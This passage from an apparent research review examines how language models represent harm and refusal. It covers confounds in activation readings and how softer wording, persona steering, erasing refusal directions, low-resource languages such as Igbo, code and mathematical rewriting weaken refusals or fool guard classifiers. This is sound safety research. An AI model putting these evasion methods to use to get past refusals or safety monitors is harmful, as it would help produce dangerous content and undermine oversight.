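where *H* and *W* again mark a harmful task and alarming wording, and *E* is 1 if the request ends in a word and 0 if not. The changes in activations that go with them are **u**, **v** and **e**. If everything else averages out, the difference between the two sets is

**r** = **u** + *d***v** + 0.65**e**.

Here *d* is how much more common alarming wording is in the harmful set, and 0.65 is the difference between 84% and 19%. Only **u** concerns the task. The term for the ending can easily dominate, because a model's activations at any token start as the numbers that represent that token. Similarly, if a developer studied the ban on reversing words using forbidden requests that all ended in a quoted word and permitted requests that all ended in a question mark, the resulting "reversal direction" could mostly detect question marks.

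To correct for this, Chang and colleagues subtracted *m*ᵢ from *p*ᵢ to compare each prompt only with others that ended in the same token. This lowered the correlation between separately pretrained models in the 21 datasets from 0.99 to 0.74, about the same as for readings along the refusal direction. The models still agreed fairly well, so the remaining variation isn't just noise. But it is only 1% to 3% of the original variation, and the agreement doesn't show that it concerns harm, since other features of wording could produce the same result. Chang and colleagues decided not to use the harmfulness direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

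The refusal direction was more reliable than the harmfulness direction. At the position that worked best, the last token of the request explained between 19% and 57% of the variation in refusal readings. When two models from separate pretraining runs treated a prompt differently, the one with the higher refusal reading tended to refuse it more often, with a correlation of 0.58 both with and without the correction for last tokens. The corresponding correlation for harmfulness readings was never stronger than 0.14.

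This weakens some of Zhao and colleagues' evidence more than the rest. Their misjudged harmful requests might have clustered with other harmful requests because both ended in similar tokens. The reply-inversion result is harder to explain this way, since moving activations toward "ends in a word" shouldn't make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues' models were also several times larger than Chang and colleagues', and may represent harm more clearly. The direction they found probably contains information about harm, but their readings of individual requests could also reflect other features.

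*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports a different test, in which 647 harmful requests each appear in three versions that have the same intent but state it more or less openly. As the wording of a request to Gemma 4 31B became less explicit, its harmfulness reading fell and the model became more likely to answer. For requests that the model refused in the most explicit version but answered in a softer one, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 times the standard deviation of readings for ordinary harmless requests.

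When softer wording got the model to answer a request it had refused, the model usually gave the help that the explicit version had asked for, even though its harmfulness reading was much lower. Karne checked this because a softer request could simply be a milder task, in which case the reading should fall. Two judge models assessed each answer as a response to the original request, and for 86% of the newly answered requests, both rated at least one answer harmful.

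This conflicts with the claim that models recognise the harm in requests they wrongly answer. Among the least explicit versions, the reading averaged about 3 for refused requests and between 1.2 and 1.5 for answered ones, on a scale where ordinary harmless requests average about 0. The answered requests were slightly closer to the harmless average than to the refused requests. Some of the drop may have the same cause as the pattern in Chang and colleagues' data, because softening a request can also change how it ends. Even then, the reading would still depend on the wording.

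Karne found similar behavior in the guard model Qwen3Guard, using a direction from indirect to blunt wording that was computed entirely from harmless requests. Adding this direction to the guard's activations for indirectly worded harmful requests raised the share flagged from 26% to 96%. A random direction of the same size left the share at 26%. Bluntness alone was therefore enough to make the guard classify these requests as unsafe.

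The most careful control for wording comes from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses 213 sets of four requests that share a topic and a sentence pattern. In each set, one request should be refused for safety reasons, and another, often about something fictional, should be refused because the model can't know the answer. The other two are controls, made by small edits that remove the reason for refusing. For example, a set might contain four questions about finding a phone number, with only the person or organisation changed.

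Son and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to separate the requests in each pair. In six models, the probes distinguished unsafe requests from their safe controls with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore differ between harmful and harmless requests even when the topic and sentence pattern match. However, Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused the two requests they should refuse and answered the two controls. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal. The probes could have detected the coming refusal instead of the harm.

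Another result suggests that the probes detected more than refusal. Probes trained on the safety pairs classified the knowledge pairs with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on the knowledge pairs reached only 58% to 63% on the safety pairs. If both kinds of probe had learned only to detect a coming refusal, each should have worked well on the other's pairs. The probes trained on the knowledge pairs, at least, must have learned something about the reason for refusing, such as signs that the model lacked the information to answer.

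### Is refusal a separate step?

The second premise is that a model can judge a request harmful and still not refuse. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, produced something like this by changing a model's activations. They computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under the opposite instructions. This direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, where −1 would mean exact opposites.

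Adding the persona direction lowered Llama's refusals on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona component at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but removing a random direction at a nearby layer had no effect. Adding the refusal direction at late layers restored up to 66% of refusals, but adding it at an early layer didn't help. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal but the persona blocks its expression.

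Part of this result follows from the design. They added the persona direction at layer 20, so removing it at layer 20 mostly cancels the change they had just made. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect because it had not yet been added. A change at layer 20 also could not have affected what earlier layers computed from the user's request. The informative result is from layer 22, where removing the persona component restored refusals to 86%. Even after two layers had processed the altered activations, they still contained enough information to produce a refusal.

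Zhong and Li classified 56% of the altered model's answers as degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly responsive, and 42% as real compliance. Such a large disturbance shows that refusal can fail late in the process, but not that an ordinary change of wording has the same effect.

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) report in *Question, Then Affirm* that a model recognised a reworded message as harmful but refused it less often than the original. In 13 selected cases where the model refused only the original, they restored the original message's activations at one layer, and the model refused the reworded message in 12. With those activations restored, the return of refusal isn't surprising in itself. But it shows that the difference responsible for the lost refusal was present at that layer, even though the model had recognised the harm.

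A model can therefore recognize that a request is harmful and still not refuse it, but not every failure to refuse follows this pattern. In Karne's data, both readings fell as the wording became less explicit. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that only some prompts written to get past safeguards lowered the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness reading high. A failure to refuse can begin at either step, and the model's answer alone doesn't show which. *HARC* (2026) tries to remedy the separation between recognition and refusal by fine-tuning models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely.

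Refusal itself appears to have more than one part. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 categories of request, including harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles.

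Son and colleagues found more similarity between the directions for safety and knowledge refusals than Joad and colleagues found between theirs, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two were most alike. Their use of matched requests may explain the difference. Joad and colleagues drew their categories from several test sets, so some of the distance between their directions could come from topic rather than refusal.

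Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and others specific to a style or subject.

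Erasing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals in the safety categories, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. Arditi and colleagues claimed that one direction is necessary for refusal. This seems to hold for harmful requests, the kind they tested, but not for requests that models decline for other reasons.

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later layers specify the reason. In Zhao and colleagues' account, the model registers harm and then refuses. The two accounts may be compatible, because Son and colleagues looked only at the end of the prompt. The model could already have registered the harm at the last token of the request, used that information to commit to a refusal, and then retrieved the reason again to write its explanation. Testing this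 would require examining the same requests at both positions.

Increasing the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything more often, so the direction doesn't itself distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. Earlier computations must make that distinction by determining how strongly each request activates the direction. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that refusal directions transfer from one language to another. But even a direction that works the same way in many settings doesn't show that refusal follows the task, because a model may activate it less strongly when a harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar form.

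### What linear readings can show

Researchers can test a harmfulness reading for invariance and sensitivity, just as they test refusal decisions. Comparing openly worded harmful requests with ordinary instructions tests neither, because both the task and the wording differ.

The direction also has to be computed from suitable examples. In the equation for **r**, the terms for alarming words and for endings disappear if both features are equally common in the harmful and harmless sets. Researchers could match the sets on these features, as Son and colleagues matched topic and sentence pattern, and then apply Chang and colleagues' correction for the last token. They would still need to test the direction on forms they hadn't used to compute it, since the sets may differ in other features of wording that nobody thought to match.

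A reading that passed these tests would show that a simple weighted sum can extract information about the task from the activations, but not that this information affects whether the model refuses. Changing the activations provides evidence about that effect, but it can also put the model in a state that no real request would produce, as the many degenerate answers in Zhong and Li's experiment suggest.

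A low reading is even harder to interpret. The information could be at a different token, in a different direction, or in a form that no single direction captures. Karne, for example, removed the harmfulness component from the bluntness direction in a guard model. Adding what remained still raised the share of flagged requests from 26% to 85%, while the harmfulness reading barely changed. Most of what drove the guard's verdict lay outside the direction meant to measure harm.

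Suppose a developer trains a model never to reverse words, then computes a direction for forbidden requests from plain English examples. The prompt `"lamp"[::-1]` has a low reading along that direction, and the model answers "pmal". The correct answer shows that the model worked out the task. The low reading suggests only that the model didn't connect the task with the forbidden requests in its training, or that it made the connection somewhere the developer didn't look.

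A model can understand a harmful request without representing it as harmful, and can represent it as harmful without refusing. The harmfulness and refusal directions can help distinguish these two failures, but only if the reading along the harmfulness direction depends on harm rather than on how bluntly the request is worded or which token comes last.

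## Other languages, code and mathematical notation

Any capable model can easily understand a request that has been paraphrased or put in another tense, because it is still in ordinary English. Translating the request into Yoruba or code can replace every word, so a tester can no longer assume that the model understands it. If refusals then change, poor comprehension is a serious possible explanation, alongside the two that activation studies try to separate.

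### Three possible failures

A model can mishandle a harmful request written in unusual notation in three ways. It may fail to parse the notation, parse the request but not detect that the task is harmful, or detect the harm and still not refuse.

Suppose a developer trains a model never to reverse words, then asks it in Swahili to write "lamp" backwards. A model that can't read Swahili might reply with a remark about lighting. A model that can read Swahili will answer "pmal" if it doesn't connect the request with the rule, or if it makes the connection but has learned to act on it only in English. The answer alone doesn't show which of these two happened.

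| Failure | Harmless requests in the same notation | Signs that the model registers harm | Answer to the harmful request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to read | wrong or confused | usually absent | unusable |
| Failure to register harm | correct | absent | useful help |
| Failure to refuse | correct | present | useful help |

The signs in the third column can come from the model's activations or from asking it whether the request could cause harm. Asking is easier, but the question may lead the model to detect something it would otherwise have missed.

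When a model misreads a prompt, its safety score can come out too high or too low. SORRY-Bench counts any answer that gives no real help as a refusal, so it would score the remark about lighting as safe. Several studies of translation would score the same remark as unsafe, because they check only whether the model refused and count everything else as compliance.

### Safe answers that aren't refusals

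In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tried to separate refusal from poor comprehension. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that directly helped with the task. A model could decline at once, or fetch the page and then decide how to answer. The requests were in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, but the pages were always in English.

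On average, the models fetched the page for 47% of the English requests and 67% of the others. The table shows the percentage of requests for which they fetched it, and the percentage of those for which they then gave a harmful answer. The last column covers Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Models | Measure | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
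| Four small open models | fetched the page | 62 | 76 | 92 |
| | then gave a harmful answer | 64 | 58 | 53 |
| Two mid-sized open models | fetched the page | 33 | 41 | 40 |
| | then gave a harmful answer | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| Four closed models | fetched the page | 39 | 44 | 71 |
| | then gave a harmful answer | 47 | 67 | 61 |

By the second measure alone, the small models became safer outside English. But their harmful answers decreased mainly on requests that separate tests showed they didn't understand. Nawal and colleagues required these models to answer in Chinese or Hindi and found that only 40% of the harmless replies they examined were real refusals. Another 52% were excuses about language difficulties or generic, mistaken or incoherent answers.

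The closed models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could usually read the requests, and their answers became more harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of English requests and 77% of Igbo requests. When it fetched the page, it gave a harmful answer 44% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Igbo. Together, these rates imply harmful answers to about 9% of all English requests and 62% of all Igbo requests.

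The four closed models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English. They fetched the page for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. To check whether models fetch more pages in Igbo simply because they are unsure what the user wants, Nawal and colleagues substituted harmless requests to summarise a page. The four models fetched the page for about 95% of these in both languages. Poor translation explains little of the rise for harmful requests, since keeping only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check of meaning reduced the average rise across all ten models from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points.

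These rates are weak evidence about ordinary chat. The model was given a page of harmful material, which makes a harmful answer easy to write, and 80 of the 296 requests concerned copyright rather than anything dangerous. The automatic judge was also less reliable in some languages. For the lower-resource languages, its verdicts on the original answers matched its verdicts on their English translations 72% to 95% of the time.

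### What languages share inside a model

A model's activations suggest that it doesn't represent each language separately. If it did, it would have to learn refusal again in each one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examined Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests translated into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

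They first trained a simple classifier to predict the language of a request from the activations at each layer. It was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The language therefore becomes harder to identify in the middle of the network and easier again near the end, where the model has to produce words in a particular language.

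At layer 11, Kompella and Mahajan computed a harmfulness direction for each language. The Indian languages' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and about 0.90 with the English direction. Such directions can pick up features other than harm, such as the way requests end, and some of these survive translation. High similarity alone therefore doesn't prove that the languages share a representation of harm.

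Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful Indian-language requests that the model had answered and added the harmfulness direction at every step of generation. The model then refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless requests given the same treatment. A random direction of equal size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. If the model had treated the harmful requests just like harmless ones, adding the harmfulness direction should have affected both equally, so the harmful requests must already have been closer to refusal.

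The languages were less alike in later layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token through a few of its 128 small subnetworks, called experts. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts whose use best predicted harm in English were also among the ten best predictors for any given Indian language. At layer 18, the overlap was at most two, about what chance would produce. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this is why refusal can work in one language and fail in another. The overlap also fell sharply in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model that complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and 28% in the Indian languages.

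Sarvam-30B detected harm in all six languages, but less strongly in the five Indian languages than in English. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages was at least one and a half times as large in English as in any Indian language, and a classifier reading the activations was about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Their conclusion that the gap between languages "is not a failure to detect harm" therefore goes a little too far.

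### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang et al. asked whether many languages also share the refusal direction. They used Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, then computed a direction in each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The test set had 572 harmful requests per language. Before any change to the activations, compliance varied greatly between languages, as these percentages show.

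| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Erasing the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, generally raising compliance to close to 90% or above in all the languages the models had previously handled safely. Adding a direction lowered compliance to near zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Gemma lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%.

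A model seems to use one refusal mechanism across languages, but harmful requests trigger it more reliably in some languages than in others. Wang et al. attribute failures to refuse in languages other than English to weak separation between the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

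But the score doesn't predict refusal very well. Llama refused nearly all the German requests despite the low score, but complied with 83% of the Yoruba ones, where the score was higher, at 0.32. Wang et al. explain that the harmful Yoruba requests formed a compact cluster, which raises the score even if that cluster lies close to the cluster of harmless requests. If so, the score can't measure how well a model detects harm in a given language.

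Yoruba was also the study's only clearly low-resource language, meaning one with little training text available. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with after she erased the direction computed from each language.

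| Direction erased | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 25 | 88 | 92 |
| English | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Belarusian | 93 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Tajik | 33 | 72 | 89 | 92 |
| Bashkir | 6 | 44 | 72 | 85 |

The high numbers on the right are misleading, because the model complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests before any change. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining refusal each direction removed. If compliance was *c*₀ before and *c*₁ after, then

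share of refusals removed = (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/(1 − *c*₀).

Erasing the English direction removed 81% of the few refusals in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik. Erasing the Tajik direction removed none of the refusals in Tajik, and erasing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often. Ivanova concludes that transfer between languages is a matter of degree, and that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language.

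Her figures support the first conclusion better than the second. By the same formula, the Tajik direction removed 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. Ivanova counts the Belarusian direction's 56% in Tajik as successful transfer, so the Tajik direction looks weakened rather than useless.

It is also uncertain what these weak directions represent. Ivanova compared directions at layer 30, where the English one worked best, but the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. The model may process these languages at different layers, in which case a comparison at one layer would miss some of what the languages share.

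It may also read them badly. Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so confused replies could account for part of the 88% and 92%. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and considers her check of the Bashkir weakest. Tajik is a useful test because it is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. If the model refused harmful requests in Persian but complied in Tajik, the unfamiliar script would be a likely cause.

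### Weak signals and missing refusals

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models usually detect harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. They extended Wang et al.'s data to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Three models refused, on average, 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 79% in medium-resource ones and 44% in low-resource ones. They also refused about 10% of harmless requests in low-resource languages.

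Those averages conceal very different patterns. The table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused in three of the low-resource languages.

| Model | Swahili: harmful / harmless | Amharic: harmful / harmless | Yoruba: harmful / harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86 / 1 | 73 / 14 | 67 / 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 / 1 | 10 / 7 | 21 / 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 / 9 | 4 / 5 | 44 / 40 |

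Gemma distinguished harmful from harmless requests well in Swahili. Qwen hardly distinguished them at all in Amharic or Yoruba, though it refused far more often in Yoruba. Testing only harmful requests would therefore make Qwen look ten times as safe in Yoruba as in Amharic.

Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and measured requests in the other languages along it. They calculated how often a random harmful request had a higher reading than a random harmless one, which would be 50% of the time if the direction carried no information. In most languages the figure was above 85%, including some in which the model refused few harmful requests. Harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower readings than those in high-resource languages, but still tended to rank above harmless requests in the same language.

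In the earlier threshold model, a low-resource language seems to weaken the evidence of harm without lowering the threshold. Two further results fit this. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but more of it was needed in lower-resource languages, and a cutoff chosen for high-resource languages often didn't suit the others. When Aziz and colleagues used a classifier with such a cutoff to decide when to add or erase the direction, Llama became worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, it became much better.

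It also helps reconcile their account with Wang et al.'s. One describes poor separation, and the other describes information that the model has but doesn't use. A signal that is present but too weak to trigger refusal would fit either description, depending on how strong a researcher required the signal to be before counting the harm as detected.

The failures that remained after the intervention differed by model. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labeled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labeled harmful and pushed toward refusal, but the model still didn't refuse them. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. The researchers added the classifier, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses the same information.

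The main weakness in the argument is that the models may not understand the low-resource languages. On a multilingual exam with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, Qwen scored between 26% and 28% in four of these languages, and Gemma scored between 23% and 29%. A poor score doesn't prove that a model can't read a language, since Gemma scored only 29% in Swahili and still told harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. Recognising that a request concerns a weapon takes less understanding than answering questions about law or chemistry, or giving useful help. Aziz and colleagues recorded only whether a model refused, so a model that recognised a dangerous topic and then wrote something useless would count as failing to act on its knowledge.

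Judgments of whether a model refused are unreliable in these languages. Wang et al. translated Gemma's Yoruba answers into English, classified them with WildGuard and found a refusal rate of 43%. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and found a rate of 67% for the same model, though they note that their judge tends to overcount refusals.

In one experiment, Nawal and colleagues kept the request in English and changed only the language in which the model had to answer. Among cases where four closed models fetched the page under both instructions, the share of harmful answers rose from 50% in English to 57% in the other language, mainly in Chinese and Hindi. The request and the page were the same each time, so something about answering in another language, rather than trouble understanding the input, made refusal less likely.

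### Code and mathematics

Researchers have found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the requests are written as code. They have also found that adding mathematical notation to a request made little difference, but thoroughly rewriting it as mathematics weakened refusal. This effect was smaller in newer models.

The result for code has at least two plausible causes. Most code in a model's training data is presumably harmless, so the model may have learned to associate code with helping, much as Xiao and colleagues' models learned to comply with requests for poems. Code can also change what the user is asking for. A request for a function that reverses any word shares a purpose with "Reverse the word 'lamp'", but the correct answer is a short program instead of "pmal". A fair comparison would use a request for the value of an expression, or two requests for a program.

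The result for mathematics is harder to explain with a simple version of mismatched generalization. If unfamiliar symbols were enough to stop refusal training from applying to a request, adding them should have weakened refusal. The rule against reversing words shows why rewriting the request thoroughly could have a different effect.

| Version | Request | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Reverse the word "lamp". | pmal |
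| Decorated | Let *w* = "lamp". Reverse the word *w*. | pmal |
| Restated | For a word *w*₁*w*₂…*w*ₙ, let *f* give *w*ₙ…*w*₂*w*₁. Find *f*("lamp"). | pmal |
| Changed | For the same *f*, show that *f*(*f*(*w*)) = *w* for every word *w*. | a short proof |

The decorated version looks mathematical but keeps the word "reverse", so a model that refuses any request containing that word will still refuse. The restated version removes the word, so the model has to recognise the operation from its definition. A model that tracks the task should refuse all of the first three requests, while one that tracks vocabulary should refuse only the plain and decorated ones. Both accounts would predict the finding that notation alone matters little, because adding notation changes neither the word nor the task.

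Only the restated version can show whether a model tracks the task or the words, and it is also the easiest to confuse with a change of task. The request for a proof uses the same function and symbols, but a correct answer needn't contain any reversed words. A model that tracks the task should give the proof. If a researcher wrote this request while trying to restate the original, and the judge checked only whether the model answered, the judge would count a correct decision as a failure.

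The remedy, as with changes of tense, is to judge the answers against the original request. If a reply to the rewritten request doesn't contain "pmal", the rewriting may have changed the task or the model may have misread it, so the reply is poor evidence about refusal.

With real harmful requests, it is harder for the judge to decide whether an answer gives the help requested in the original. After a thorough rewriting, the model may discuss a harmful activity only in general terms, without the details that would make the answer useful. Reported drops in refusal for mathematical rewritings could therefore overstate how often the model helps with tasks it would refuse in plain language.

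### Whether greater capability helps

More capable models read more notations, which gives users more ways to put a harmful request. They may also recognise harm in more of them. Let *u* be the share of harmful requests in some notation that a model can read and carry out. Let *h* be the share of those in which it registers harm, and *r* the share of registered ones that it refuses. Then, if a request in which it registers no harm always gets an answer,

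unsafe compliance = *u*(1 − *hr*).

As models become more capable, their unsafe compliance rate can rise before it falls. If a weak model can carry out 20% of requests in Igbo and refuses none of them, its rate is 20%. If a better model can carry out 90% and refuses half of those, its rate is 45%. If a third model can carry out all of them and refuses 95%, its rate is 5%. Once a model can read nearly everything, *u* can barely increase, and any improvement in *h* or *r* lowers the rate.

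Under the formula, unsafe compliance remains at *u*(1 − *r*) even if a model registers harm in every request, so better comprehension can't reduce it further. If the problem is that models have trouble acting on weak or unfamiliar signals of harm, as Aziz and colleagues believe, better comprehension won't fix it unless it also strengthens those signals.

Evidence for the rising part of the curve comes from Wei and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read, and from the contrast between small and closed models in Nawal and colleagues' study. Evidence for the falling part is weaker. Newer models are more robust to mathematical rewriting, but developers have also changed their safety training, so the improvement may not come from greater capability. In the low-resource languages Aziz and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 9B refused 70% of harmful requests,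 compared with 29% for Qwen2.5 7B and 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models are similar in size, so differences in training probably matter a lot. Results for a single language can also differ in direction, as Zhou and colleagues found with Chinese.

In widely spoken languages, the gap appears to have nearly closed for some recent models. *Section 8*, an online summary of safety results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Overall, the model gave harmless answers to 97.8% of harmful requests. The topic of a request mattered far more than its language. The model failed on over 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, and these failures accounted for almost all of its shortfall compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly slightly less often than Opus 5, which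 Anthropic also attributes mainly to requests about illegal substances.

Those seven languages all have large amounts of text online, so good results in them may not hold in Igbo or Tajik. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, fetched the harmful page for 24% of requests in Chinese and 25% in Hindi, close to its 21% in English. The rate in Haitian Creole was 74%.

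## Variable binding and tasks the model must piece together

Some requests don't state their task. A request in Igbo or index notation does, even if the model has trouble reading it, but "Do to 'lamp' what Ann did to 'boy' to get 'yob'" has no word for reversing in any language. The model can identify the task only by putting the parts of the request together. If refusal depends on the task, a model trained never to reverse words should decline this request too.

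To do so, the model needs compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts it learned separately. Cognitive scientists debated whether neural networks could have this ability decades before anyone trained one to refuse harmful requests.

### Phrase books and grammars

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that language ability is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands some sentences also understands certain related ones. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might understand only one of them, because a person can learn any page without learning the rest. English speakers know that sentences have parts, and that a phrase that can come before "loves" can also come after it.

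Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the argument to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations of the two thoughts must be made of the same parts. In their view, the neural networks of the time had no such parts. They concluded that the mind could not be a network of that kind, although a network might serve as the hardware for a system of structured symbols.

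A model can also learn to refuse either particular phrasings or a general kind of request. It might learn to refuse "Reverse the word 'lamp'" and its French translation as two unrelated facts, or it might refuse any request that amounts to reversing a word. A model need not be as systematic in refusing requests as it is in understanding them. If it understands them by general rules but refuses only particular phrasings, it would produce the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

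### Learning to jump twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the philosophical argument into a test called SCAN, which pairs each of 20,910 commands with a sequence of actions. The commands are built from 13 words. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, and "jump thrice" means jumping three times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language before the transformer, on some commands and tested them on others. The table gives the best network's accuracy for each way of dividing the commands.

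| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks did well when the test commands resembled the training commands. One network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But the networks couldn't work out "jump twice" from "jump", "run" and "run twice".

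"Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while jumping appeared in training only as the answer to "jump". The network hadn't learned that jumping is the same sort of thing as running. Its representation of "run" was similar to those of "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, but the closest representation to that of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

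Lake and Baroni then added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38% with 8 added commands, 78% with 16, and 88% with 32. The network learned to combine "jump" gradually, from examples, whereas a rule would have covered every combination at once. Even the successful "turn left" network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

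A forbidden task in refusal data may be like "jump", because the model sees it refused only when a user asks for it plainly. The comparison is loose, since these networks began with no knowledge, while a language model has seen word reversal in many settings during pretraining. But it may have seen the refusal in only one setting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment is consistent with this explanation, because training on a few hundred refusals of past-tense requests was enough to make the model refuse other requests in that tense.

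### Practice at combining

A standard transformer can pass the "jump" test if its training rewards combining words in new ways. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), a reply to the 1988 argument, replaced the single fixed set of commands with 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented grammar. Each episode gave the network some worked examples and then tested it on new combinations. Word meanings changed between episodes, so the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to learn how to work them out from the examples and combine them.

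They compared the network with 25 people on a made-up language. One of its words, "kiki", swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. If "dax" means red and "lug" means blue, "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. People got 80.7% of the new combinations right. The network, trained partly on imitations of human mistakes, got 82.4% when it sampled its answers. Its best version got all of them right when it always gave its most probable answer.

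Lake and Baroni repeatedly swapped the meanings of words while training a transformer on SCAN. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer trained without the swaps. But its error rate was 100% on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems as a whole, even if its words are new. The network learned one way of combining things but did not become systematic in general.

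Other researchers have since reached near-perfect scores on SCAN. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that their methods need extra training data or drastic changes to the network's design, and that nobody has shown that those changes work well beyond such tests.

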